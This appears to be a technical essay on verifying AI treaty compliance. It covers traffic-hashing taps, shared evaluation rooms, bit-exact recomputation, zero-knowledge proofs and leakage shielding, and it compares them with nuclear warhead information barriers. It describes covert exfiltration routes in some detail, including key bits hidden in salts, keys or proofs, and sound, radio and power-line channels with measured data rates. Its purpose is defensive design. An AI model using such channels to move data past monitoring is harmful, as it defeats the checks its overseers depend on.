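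In Cankaya's system overview, the host also writes a manifest, which labels each hash as part of an answer, a file download or something else. The inspector doesn't have to believe the manifest, because he uses it only to choose what to challenge, and the evaluation room later checks whether the labels are true.

Months later, the inspector challenges the first hash. The host has to feed both questions, both answers and the technical details of how the model ran into the evaluation room. The computers there rebuild the packets, hash them and compare the result with the challenged hash. They then run the model on the same questions, check that it gives the recorded answers, and apply the agreed rule. If the host has broken the rule, the room could output the hashes of the suspicious data instead of only the challenged hash.

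The process can also stop early. Missing data count as a failure, just as a mismatched hash does, so the host has good reason to keep several copies. If the data match but the model gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work or the technical details, or something may have malfunctioned. If the computers' results differ, nothing leaves the room and people have to investigate.

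If the groups are large, challenging a single hash brings many unrelated customers' data into the room, but if they are small, the inspector can more easily work out the data without a challenge.

### Guessing the data behind a hash

Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, but the inspector can guess the data, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. If each packet contained one token in a standard wrapper and had its own hash, the inspector could prepare a table of the hashes of all possible packets. The table would have about 200,000 entries, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the inspector could read every answer by looking up its hashes.

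Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much text a hash needs to cover to stop the inspector from guessing it by trial and error. They assume he has a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner's, which could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses a month. If any token could follow any other, he could guess sequences of nearly four tokens. If only a thousand tokens are plausible at each point, he could guess nearly seven. They therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing a hundred packets together, which they think eliminates the problem.

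Ten tokens is probably too few. An inspector guessing for a month can cover about 69 bits of uncertainty, and can use a language model to try the most likely continuations first. The best compression that Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues achieved, to 9 per cent, is about three bits per token if a token is four letters long. At that rate, a month of guessing covers about 23 tokens.

A hundred tokens of ordinary text would be safe from this attack, but length doesn't help when the inspector already has a good idea of the content. To find out whether the host has downloaded a certain public dataset, he can hash the dataset himself and look for matches, as long as he can work out where each group of packets begins. His agents could also pose as customers and send many requests. If 99 of the 100 packets in a group contained text they already knew, he would only have to guess the last one.

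The usual remedy is a salt, a random number that is hashed along with the data. If the host gave the tap a new secret 256-bit salt for every group, the inspector would have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible even if he knows the data exactly. The salt wouldn't help the host claim later that the data was different, because the host would need to find other data and another salt that produce the same hash. The host has to supply the salt, though, because a tampered tap that chose its own could hide part of a stolen key in it, as a module can with the random number in a signature.

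Neither design includes a salt. Cankaya and colleagues rely on larger groups and on details in the hashed data that an outsider can't predict, such as timestamps, but they expect future message formats might leave such details out. Salts would add little overhead, since the host could calculate them all from one secret key and would only have to hand over the relevant ones in the evaluation room.

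### Three computers that have to agree

The tap can be a simple device that runs no software, but the evaluation room needs powerful programmable computers to run large models and judge what people used the models for. The inspector will insist on bringing his own. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Splitters give every cluster the same inputs, and a result can leave only if all the clusters agree.

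If the inspector's cluster tried to put part of a key into its verdict, the clusters' outputs wouldn't match, and nothing would leave the module. The host's cluster can't turn a "fail" into a "pass" either. It can block a "fail" by disagreeing, but that leads to an investigation. A third cluster would help show which of the other two was at fault, if rival states can find a third party they both trust.

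This protection fails if one flaw lets a spy control all three clusters, so Cankaya wants them to share as little design and code as possible. There is little practical experience with this. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, a research system that compares results from untrusted processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it didn't test whether diversity helps.

Each side also has to worry about its own AI chips, which are too complicated to secure against every software attack. Cankaya therefore puts a small, simple processor in charge of them. This processor gives the AI chip the recorded question but not the recorded answer, and then itself compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A corrupted chip can therefore match the recorded answer only by doing the calculation.

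Cankaya tolerates far more leakage from the host's ordinary servers, where the worry is that the host will smuggle data, than from the evaluation room. In the room, the inspector's own programmable computers handle model weights, customers' requests and training data in plain form, and "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential". Unlike a tap, which can only pass on the data it receives, a computer in the room can search thousands of documents for the most valuable fact and reduce it to a yes or no. Random sampling doesn't limit the computers' access to the weights, because they need all of them to recompute even a short answer.

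The room is small, perhaps three racks of servers, so the host can guard it much more closely than a whole data centre. But a country with many data centres would need many such rooms, and each is another place where secrets could leak. Sharing a few rooms among data centres would reduce that number, but the host would then have to send its secrets out of the building, which Cankaya's design otherwise forbids even in encrypted form.

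### Committing to encrypted traffic

A tap that handles plaintext has the host's secrets in its memory, even if it can't easily send them anywhere. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* avoids this by proposing a device that records commitments to traffic while it is still encrypted. This device is also called an interlock, but it sits on the network rather than beside a chip. Without the keys, a tampered interlock could learn at most when data passed and how much. Encryption also prevents the inspector from checking guesses about the content, because the inspector can't tell what a guessed sentence would look like encrypted.

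Cankaya and colleagues allow for the same arrangement, with the host storing the key to each connection so that the evaluation room can decrypt the data later. They warn that a host that chooses its own keys could hide messages in them, and suggest generating the keys with the same joint coin flip used for the random header numbers. But both sides' devices learn the result of that coin flip, so the inspector's device would have the keys. It would be safer for the host to commit to its half of each key in advance and reveal it only in the evaluation room.

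In the interlock design, the inspector occasionally picks an output at random, and the host must show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well, though not necessarily perfectly. Whatever the calculation can't predict could be smuggled data. If the calculation gives a token a probability of *p*, that token can hide about log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is one bit at 50 per cent and 0.014 bits at 99 per cent. A 500-token answer, with each token predicted at 99 per cent, could hide about seven bits.

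Somebody still has to work with the plaintext to make this comparison. The proposal offers three ways to keep it confidential: the host recomputes inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, the inspector recomputes inside an enclosure that the host controls, or the host supplies a zero-knowledge proof. If the host recomputes in the inspector's enclosure, the plaintext stays on the host's chips, but the inspector could have hidden sensors in the walls. If the inspector recomputes in the host's enclosure, the inspector's chips process all of the plaintext, but the host controls every way data can leave.

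### Why results have to match bit for bit

Honest computers with different chips may give slightly different answers to the same question. In the evaluation room, this could make the three clusters disagree about a borderline case, and every disagreement blocks a verdict and calls for an investigation. If the rules allow small differences, the host can use them to smuggle data out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the best approximate checks still leave room for about 0.1 bits of smuggled data per token. With 200,000 chips running at full speed, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

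The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip adds billions of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it processes together (the batch size).

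*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether this order is predictable. The tests ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in several number formats, using two common, unmodified programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model across chips were all the same. The results did not depend on which individual chip did the work or which cloud company owned it.

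Some models compressed to whole-number formats were the exception. With one version of the software, Qwen 3 8B gave different results from run to run because the chip added partial sums in whatever order they arrived. Switching to another routine for the same compressed model solved the problem. Cankaya says routines that add in arrival order have become rare.

The host would therefore have to record only one number at each step, the batch size, because the other conditions rarely change. Cankaya also found that the contents of other requests in a batch never affected the result, so the evaluation room can check one customer's answer without seeing anyone else's.

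That may not be true of all software. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports similar tests on programs that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs gave identical results, and changing the batch size or the type of processor altered them slightly, much as Cankaya found. But one format, which sets its scale by the largest number in the whole batch, shifted results by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs. A host using such a format would also have to submit the data of other customers in the same batch.

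Recomputation can be done on different chips from the original ones. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how Nvidia chips round at each step. It includes a four-gigabyte table of one chip instruction's results. The program predicted the results of four types of chip, including the A100 and H100. Most tests covered individual parts of Qwen 3 4B, but one was a full pass through its 36 layers. The program is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed, and the tests used a small model, with 4 billion parameters.

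According to Cankaya, rounding errors reveal which hardware and software the host used. This helps the inspector catch false claims, but the host may consider its software a secret. The detailed numbers must therefore never leave the evaluation room, and the host must bring in any custom software that affects the rounding.

A host could instead change how its models calculate. Cankaya cites earlier work that made results independent of batch size but slowed the chips by about 20 per cent. He also cites a claim by the Chinese company DeepSeek that it can do this with minimal slowdown. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using only whole numbers, which always add up to the same total. It reports identical results on ordinary processors and graphics chips. On a test image, a model for outlining objects run this way marked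 exactly the same pixels as the usual version. The paper doesn't claim that its method is as fast as ordinary optimised software, and speed would matter a great deal to an AI company.

### Proofs that reveal no data

A zero-knowledge proof could make the evaluation room unnecessary. The host publishes a commitment to its weights and later proves that a model with those weights produces a given output from a given input. The host can also keep the input and output secret by publishing only commitments to them. The inspector checks the proof on his own computer at home, without needing the weights.

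Such proofs save work by making random checks. If the host claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*, the inspector can pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion, and a wrong *C* almost never passes. A zero-knowledge proof uses similar checks on hidden numbers, so the inspector learns that the checks passed but not what the numbers were.

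Producing the proof is much slower than running the model. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) compares this proving time with those of newer systems in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token.

| System | Model tested | Picoseconds per parameter and token | The 2024 task at that rate | Zero-knowledge |
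|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | 803 seconds | yes |
| *Sable* | 32 billion parameters | 0.48 to 0.75 | 13 to 20 seconds | not yet |
| FlashProve | a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56 (counting only the parameters in use) | 15 seconds | yes |

Faster chips account for part of the improvement, and the systems don't prove quite the same thing. FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, and some of the work grows faster than text length. Without a graphics chip, proofs take a long time even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters) and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the overhead of existing proofs prohibitive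 and propose lighter ones.

The computation needed for proofs may be manageable in arms control, because the inspector needs only a sample. Cankaya considers a data centre with 200,000 chips, 100 of which only produce proofs, at zkLLM's speed. They could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs were valid, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules. At FlashProve's rate, two chips would be enough. Cankaya expects a model a hundred times larger to need ten times as many chips, but this assumes that a trend from models of up to 13 billion parameters continues at much larger sizes.

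A more basic problem is that most proof systems don't reproduce the chip's rounding. They use whole numbers, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the chip performed, and the two results may again only nearly match. *Sable* fixes every rounding step in the calculation it proves but isn't yet zero-knowledge. Cankaya suggests running the rounding program inside a proof, and calls this an open and intricate problem.

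### Proving a training run

Proving an entire training run is far harder than proving a single answer, because a large run repeats its calculations millions of times. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that the host could avoid most of that cost by proving only randomly chosen steps.

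In this design, the host commits to the training data, the initial weights and a description of the model before training begins. During training, its chips hash some intermediate results in every layer, while network taps hash the traffic between machines. When the inspector challenges a step, the host repeats it on its own chips. It then proves that the results match the earlier hashes and that a random selection of them is correct down to the rounding. If at least 1 per cent of the entries in a table are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random has less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing every error.

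Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of the increase would come from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, which caused a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when they measured it on eight chips with a 7-billion-parameter model. The proofs themselves would add a fraction of a per cent.

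They think a working demonstration is possible within about three years, but list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the step that works out how to adjust the weights. They say nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a model with even a million parameters, and that they would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible. The design also leaves out training spread over several data centres, reinforcement learning, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The last two are increasingly important at the frontier, so even a successful demonstration would cover only part of what an AI treaty would need to cover.

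*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that, with a 512-token sample, proving the parts of training it covers takes from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters, or nearly half an hour for the largest model. Because training keeps changing the weights, the host might have to repeat the commitment for every step the inspector challenges.

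### What a proof still gives away

Cankaya points out that systems like zkLLM hide the weights but not the architecture, since the inspector has to know the structure of the calculation to check the proof. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture of simpler image-recognition models, revealing only their approximate size. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's computation layer by layer, and each proof is about 3.6 kilobytes regardless of the layer's size. It claims to reveal nothing about the architecture beyond what the host discloses, but its tests of complete layers used very small ones. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the inspector could still work out the number of layers and the rough size of the model.

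The proven statement reveals some information, as a one-bit verdict does. But the host makes the proof, so an inspector can't hide a stolen key in it without tampering with the host's software. The host could, however, hide a message of its own in the proof's random numbers.

Proofs don't replace the tap either. A proof can show that a calculation is correct, but only hashes of the real traffic show that the data centre performed it. If the tap hashes plaintext, one of the inspector's devices still sees users' requests. To prevent this, the host would need a tap on encrypted traffic and proofs that also cover the decryption, which would make the proofs slower. Even checking one 64-byte block of a standard hash takes about 80 times as much work inside a proof as multiplying and adding two numbers, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

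### Working code and paper designs

The software is further along than the hardware. Cankaya's rounding program runs and is public, and several teams have measured proofs for models with billions of parameters. The tap is still a simulation, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic in hardware at the necessary speed. Nobody has implemented packet-header cleaning as a fixed circuit either.

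The interlock proposal ends with a plan for a prototype, and the evaluation room is a design on paper, in a working draft that Cankaya published in June 2026 to invite corrections. A few of the room's parts have precedents. For example, researchers built a small circuit called TrustGuard that repeats a processor's arithmetic before letting any results out. Its description took 3,543 lines of code, short enough that experts might be able to prove it correct. But TrustGuard relies on one trusted circuit, whereas the evaluation room needs several computers, each designed for the possibility that the others are compromised.

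According to Cankaya, the engineering firm Amodo Design is doing the most practical work on the taps. It has compared different kinds of tap and is investigating whether passive splitters leave enough light on the fastest cables inside a data centre. It has also run early experiments on wiping a computer's memory in a way an inspector can verify.

Some of the remaining problems concern setup. Somebody has to install three computers that each treat the others as untrusted, and some device has to put the host's data onto the fibre before the splitters copy them. Cankaya also leaves open how to power the evaluation room securely.

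## Leaks outside the cables: emissions, power lines and stored data

A one-bit verdict and a gateway that blocks everything else protect the host only if the module can't send signals another way, such as through a wall or a power cable. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their own tap has this limit, since they assume the monitored cables are the only way out of the data centre. They leave the isolation of the building to others, and name radio, power lines and heat as paths that somebody still has to close. They also think that trying to rule out even single-bit leaks is probably futile.

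MIRI's survey of May 2026 lists the physical paths a leak could take. Computers give off radio waves. Sound travels through air, through racks and floors that touch, and along cooling pipes and the water in them. Power cables, metal pipes and cooling water conduct electrical signals. A strand of optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick, so somebody could hide one inside almost any solid object. People can also carry devices in and out. MIRI thinks a defender can cover every such path, but calls this a strong claim and asks readers to look for gaps.

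The survey cites experiments that measured how fast some of these paths can carry data.

| Path | Rate achieved | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Sound through 6 centimetres of steel | 17 million bits a second | 15 millionths of a second |
| Sound through 6 metres of air | 180,000 bits a second | 1.4 thousandths of a second |
| Radio through 15 centimetres of concrete | 100,000 bits a second | 2.6 thousandths of a second |
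| Power line, with no added hardware | 1,000 bits a second | a quarter of a second |
| Magnetic field through a metal cage, at 1.5 metres | 40 bits a second | 6.4 seconds |

The sound experiments used purpose-built equipment under good conditions, so a device hidden in a working data centre would probably be slower. The radio experiment used only ordinary computer parts.

### Keeping a signal below the noise

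The host can count the messages on a cable, but it can't count signals it doesn't know about. It can still limit how much they carry, because of a result called the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR)

*C* is the maximum number of bits per second that a channel can carry, and *B* is the width of its frequency band in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise at the receiver. The spy can't exceed this limit with any encoding, and real equipment never quite reaches it.

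Suppose a defender wants to limit a leak through a 1-gigahertz-wide band to 1 kilobit a second. Then log₂(1 + SNR) can be at most 1,000 divided by a billion, or 0.000001, so the SNR can be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 0.0000007. The noise therefore has to be at least about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. In decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, the signal-to-noise ratio can be at most about −62.

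### Walls, filters and added noise

The defender can lower the signal-to-noise ratio by weakening the signal on its way out, by adding noise, or by forcing the spy to transmit a weaker signal to avoid detection. MIRI's example defence for a group of eight server racks uses all three methods.

MIRI's design starts with a sheet-metal enclosure. A millimetre of steel absorbs nearly all radio waves at the frequencies that matter most, so the weak points are the openings for cables, water and air, which all pass through channels with at least two right-angled bends. Metal also stops most airborne sound. The racks stand apart on soft mounts to keep vibrations from spreading. Cooling water falls through open air into a transparent tank. This gap keeps sound from travelling along the water and would expose any cable hidden in the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone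 drills up from a tunnel.

Power cables are harder to protect, because a filter that blocks every signal would block the power too. Commercial filters let through frequencies up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that this could let each cable leak 10,000 bits a second or more, and a group of eight racks has 64 cables. MIRI therefore adds noise to the cables and expects this to reduce the leak to tens of bits a second per cable.

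The noise has to be unpredictable, or a spy could subtract it. The defender knows what noise it is adding, so it can subtract that noise from its own sensor readings and check for any remaining signal. MIRI cites a test in which ordinary radios reduced the noise by 39 decibels this way, a factor of about 8,000. The spy's signal then has to be too weak for the defender's sensors to detect, even though they can pick up much weaker signals than the spy's receiver can.

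If the noise source is inside the enclosure, the wall weakens the noise along with the signal, so it hardly lowers the signal-to-noise ratio outside until the escaping noise is fainter than the natural background. MIRI puts its radio noise inside, partly because noise outside could disturb other equipment and raise legal problems. A defender worried about a receiver beyond the wall would need a second noise source between that wall and an outer one.

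Inspectors then check that the defences still work. They can switch on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measure how much of its signal gets out, and look for antennas, sound transmitters or fibres that have no legitimate purpose there. Guards and cameras have to protect the defences. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that reveal tampering, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that people could check on site.

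MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. It expects the total to stay below 1 per cent of the cluster's cost. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers build suitable power filters to order, mostly by hand, and MIRI had trouble estimating the cost of mass production. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, and taking ten racks apart could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The survey is based on a three-week literature review, with no experiment or prototype. MIRI expects states to want to build and attack a prototype before they rely on the design.

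### What a kilobit a second means to each side

MIRI tolerates a few kilobits a second because it is concerned about the host smuggling data. A host guarding against the inspector's module can't accept that rate, because even 1 kilobit a second can leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

Limiting the radio path to one bit a day, as much as a daily verdict leaks, requires a signal-to-noise ratio of about −141 decibels over the same 1-gigahertz band. That is 86 million times lower than in MIRI's example. MIRI mentions enclosures, designed to a US National Security Agency specification, that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels. If a module transmitted with the same power as the noise at the spy's receiver, such an enclosure would still let through up to 0.14 bits a second, enough to leak a key in half an hour. To get down to one bit a day, the host would also have to make the noise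 at the receiver more than 12,000 times as powerful as the module's transmission.

The survey also sets aside heat and low-frequency magnetic fields because they carry so little data. At 40 bits a second, the magnetic path in the table would take over 400 years to leak a model with 70 billion parameters, so an inspector can ignore it. But the host has to guard against it because it would leak a key in six seconds. Even if power cables met MIRI's target of leaking only tens of bits a second, each could leak a key in under half a minute.

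Some defences against a host that smuggles out data create new risks for an honest host. MIRI's plan puts the inspector's antennas and other sensors next to the host's servers, where they could also eavesdrop. In 2013, according to the survey, researchers recovered encryption keys by listening to the faint sounds a computer made while calculating. Cankaya would therefore let the inspector's sensors send only an alarm, and have both sides check that the sensors work as specified. The host still has to count the alarm in its leakage budget. MIRI also suggests keeping the sensors' full sensitivity secret, so that a smuggler has to assume the worst. A host can do this with its own sensors, but it would be unwise to accept a rival's antenna without knowing what it can pick up.

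The host has an advantage over a spying module because it owns the building. A smuggling host controls both ends of the secret link and can put a receiver right beside the server, but a spying module has to reach a receiver that somebody has planted indoors, carried in or set up beyond the fence. Keeping people and unknown equipment several metres from the module prevents anyone from picking up many weak signals that would pass through a wall.

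### Three racks or a whole data centre

The evaluation room has about three racks, so it is much easier to protect with distance, thick walls and strong noise than a hundred thousand chips are.

A host guarding one room could use the existing standards for secret government rooms, because it wants almost no leakage and needs few parts. Cankaya rejects these standards for whole data centres because they aim for almost no leakage and manufacturers assemble the parts slowly and in small numbers. The host could also afford the parts. At the top of MIRI's range, protecting three racks would cost about $56,000. Even a hundred times that, $5.6 million, is about a thousandth of the price of the racks for 100,000 chips.

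The room also doesn't serve customers, so the host can run it slowly and switch it off between audits, which stops every emission that depends on power. It needs only a few fibres, so there are fewer openings to guard.

Supplying power securely is harder. The host could put batteries inside the enclosure, charge them between audits, and disconnect the power cable while the inspector's computers handle secrets. Three racks, each with 72 chips using up to 1,200 watts per chip, would draw about 260 kilowatts. Running them for an hour would take roughly the battery capacity of four electric cars. The enclosure would still need cooling. Petrie and Aarne describe a closed coolant loop inside a sealed enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so no liquid crosses.

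The inspector may object to the host controlling the power. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks in which a precisely timed voltage disturbance makes a chip accept software with an invalid signature. Both sides would therefore want to examine the batteries, and the inspector's computers would need their own protection against sudden voltage changes.

A guarantee processor has to stay beside the AI chip, so it can't be put in a small shielded room. A host that accepts one in every enclosure therefore has to hold the entire data centre to the strict standard. If it instead accepts a few taps at the edge of the building and one evaluation room, it has far less to shield.

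### What the module remembers

Secrets can also leave the building in the module's memory. An inspector who carries out a one-terabyte drive could take as much data as a one-bit daily verdict would transmit in 22 billion years.

Even a simple tap stores some plaintext. The tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed holds traffic briefly to hide the timing of packets. At 100 gigabits a second, a 10-millisecond delay keeps about 125 megabytes in its memory at any time. A guarantee processor may contain snapshots of the chip's memory and months of logs. It also holds keys. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each chip encrypts everything it sends with a single key and gives that key to every chip that has to read the data. They note that whoever breaks into one module can then read the traffic of all the chips that send to it. A spy who had recorded that traffic could decrypt it with the keys from a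 discarded module.

Modules will need replacing often if each AI chip has one. Using Meta's records from training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. If only a tenth of them required new hardware, workers would have to open or discard about five sealed enclosures every day. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips in larger enclosures, so that a few can fail before anyone has to open one.

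Neither side will want the other to keep a failed module. The inspector would like to take it home to find out why it failed and whether the host tampered with it, but the host's secrets would leave with it. If the host keeps it, the host's engineers have unlimited time to extract the signing key. The inspector can make that key useless by giving each module a different key and publicly retiring it when the module is removed. Earlier reports are also safe, because the inspector already has them. The inspector then loses little by leaving the module with the host, except the chance to examine it in his own laboratory. The two sides could examine it together on site instead.

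### Proving that memory is empty

Before anybody repairs or reuses a module, the host will want proof that it contains no secrets. A tampered module could keep its data and report that it was deleted, so a delete command isn't enough. A proof of secure erasure instead fills the memory with numbers that leave no space for anything else.

samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes Amodo Design's first tests of this. The checker sends a starting number, which the device uses to calculate a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones, until its memory is full. The checker then asks for the hashes at randomly chosen places and sets a deadline for each answer. A device that has kept secret data in one of those places has to recalculate the missing hash. In the tests on server hardware, the processor could compute 40,900 hashes in the allotted millisecond, but recalculating a missing one required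 at least 65,536.

Amodo erased more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory in a small Raspberry Pi computer, along with an attached disk. samdorey estimates that wiping a server tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 type would take about 43 minutes without its disks, based on speeds measured on hardware with Nvidia's older H200 chips. With the disks it could take more than 24 hours, because a test drive rated at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160. samdorey has already corrected the calculation behind these estimates once, after leaving out part of a security requirement.

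The wiping program itself takes up memory, so a little always goes unwiped. Amodo hopes to keep this below one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), and hasn't yet worked out how to wipe network switches. Its method is meant for an inspector checking that the host's servers have kept no forbidden work, and a gibibyte is only about a two-thousandth of a two-terabyte model. When the host checks the inspector's module instead, a gibibyte is a serious gap, because it could hold 33 million keys.

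A module with little memory and no disk would help. The host could store the evidence itself, as it does with a tap, and clear the module by cutting its power, since ordinary working memory soon loses its contents without it. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an enclosure that reacts to tampering needs a battery to keep its sensors running, and a tampered module could use that battery to preserve a key. Wiping fills only the memory that the host knows about, so it would miss a hidden memory chip, which the host could find only by taking the module apart.

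Regular wiping is still useful while the module is in service. If the host changes its keys every week and successfully wipes the module at the same time, a module limited to one bit a day can leak at most seven bits of any key.

At the end of a module's life, the host is safer destroying it on site. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that respond to tampering by destroying the chip with a voltage surge or a material that burns at intense heat. They propose this to stop a state from using AI chips after breaking the module's controls. A host would probably not want a rival's device to be able to destroy its hardware, and a chip that no longer works may still contain readable data. The host would do better to grind up the memory chips itself while the inspector watches, and keep the remains.

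## What nuclear warhead inspections showed about shared measuring devices

Nuclear laboratories have spent decades trying to build a device that two rivals would both trust to measure a secret object. Before a host dismantles a warhead under a treaty, the inspector may want proof that the sealed container holds a real one. A radiation detector can provide that proof, but its readings can also reveal how much plutonium or uranium the warhead contains and how its designers arranged it. The laboratories therefore developed information barriers, which take the secret readings and show the inspector only an agreed result, usually pass or fail.

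*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concluded that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a secret object and whose result an inspector would firmly believe.

Some of these devices check attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. Others compare the object's radiation with a template, which is a recording of the radiation from a reference warhead. The inspector has reason to trust that warhead, perhaps because he picked it at random from a missile. Template devices work faster and with simpler detectors, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret.

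### The last pair of hands

Each device had to pass certification, which gives the host confidence that the device leaks nothing, and authentication, which gives the inspector confidence that the result is genuine and the host has not rigged the device. According to Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, both mean checking that the equipment does what the two sides agreed on and nothing else.

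MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that each side wants to make this check in private and to be the last to make it. Someone left alone with the device can swap a chip, so one side's examination loses its value as soon as the other takes the device away. Brotz therefore treats equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it from a shop. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains that a host can get a green light whenever it wants one if it owns the warhead, builds the machine and controls the room.

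Sastre (1988), in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, proposed that the host examine the measuring device before the measurement and the inspector examine it afterwards. The host would take the device apart and look for hidden transmitters. After the measurement, both sides would seal it in a container, and the inspector would accept the result only after examining the device at home. Sastre chose this order because the host's loss would be harder to repair. An inspector who discovered cheating days later would have miscounted a few warheads for a few days, but a host could never take back a warhead design that the inspector had learned.

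The device must hold no data about the warhead when it leaves the host's country. Sastre wanted a nearly obsolete computer with no hard disk or other memory that keeps its contents without power. Every measurement would take the same time, so inspectors couldn't learn anything from its length. But a hidden memory chip could still carry the warhead's design out of the country.

MacArthur and colleagues avoid this risk by using several identical copies of the device. The two sides design it together, and the host certifies all the copies. The inspector then chooses one at random for the measurement and one or more others, which have never been near a warhead, to take home and dismantle.

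Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector measures with one and takes two others home to check. The host has the best chance of cheating undetected if it rigs three. There is then a 17.5 per cent chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home two clean ones, but a 53 per cent chance that he takes home at least one rigged copy. The calculation assumes that his laboratory can recognise a rigged copy and that nobody can touch the chosen device between the draw and the measurement. MacArthur and colleagues admit that how to carry out random selection in practice is not well understood.

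### CIVET and its Russian reviewers

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York built CIVET in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a gamma-ray detector connected to a custom-built computer with no operating system. The inspector saw only "go" or "no-go". The inspector supplied a memory card containing a check code for every word of the agreed program, and if an instruction did not match its code, the computer stopped before carrying it out.

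A team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics then evaluated the American design, much as a rival state's engineers would have to evaluate an AI module. They praised the simple hardware and detailed documentation. But the American programmers had used commercial compilers and libraries (ready-made software) for which no description was available, so the reviewers could not account for everything in the program.

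The reviewers also considered how each side might cheat. Someone could disguise a memory chip as a capacitor, an ordinary electrical part, and keep it running with a hidden battery. The reviewers thought the simplest way to find such a battery was to turn the power off and check for any remaining voltage. The host could also rig the software to behave correctly in every test but give a false result when it detected a radioactive label on the object.

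American officials used CIVET on warheads and warhead parts in exercises run under the energy and defence departments, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*. These were not treaty inspections.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way for the agency to verify plutonium from nuclear weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the AVNG, the device specified for this purpose. It would give a yes-or-no result after checking whether a container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the plutonium mass exceeded an agreed threshold.

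The AVNG would have an open mode, in which the inspector could measure harmless samples and see all the data, and a secure mode, which would show only yes-or-no answers. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", would cut the power and so erase the working memory if anyone tried to get into the device during a secret measurement. The measuring equipment would have no data connection to the watchdog or the mode switches, so it could not use them to detect whether an object was secret. An inspector who had tested the equipment in open mode would therefore have reason to expect the same behaviour in secure mode.

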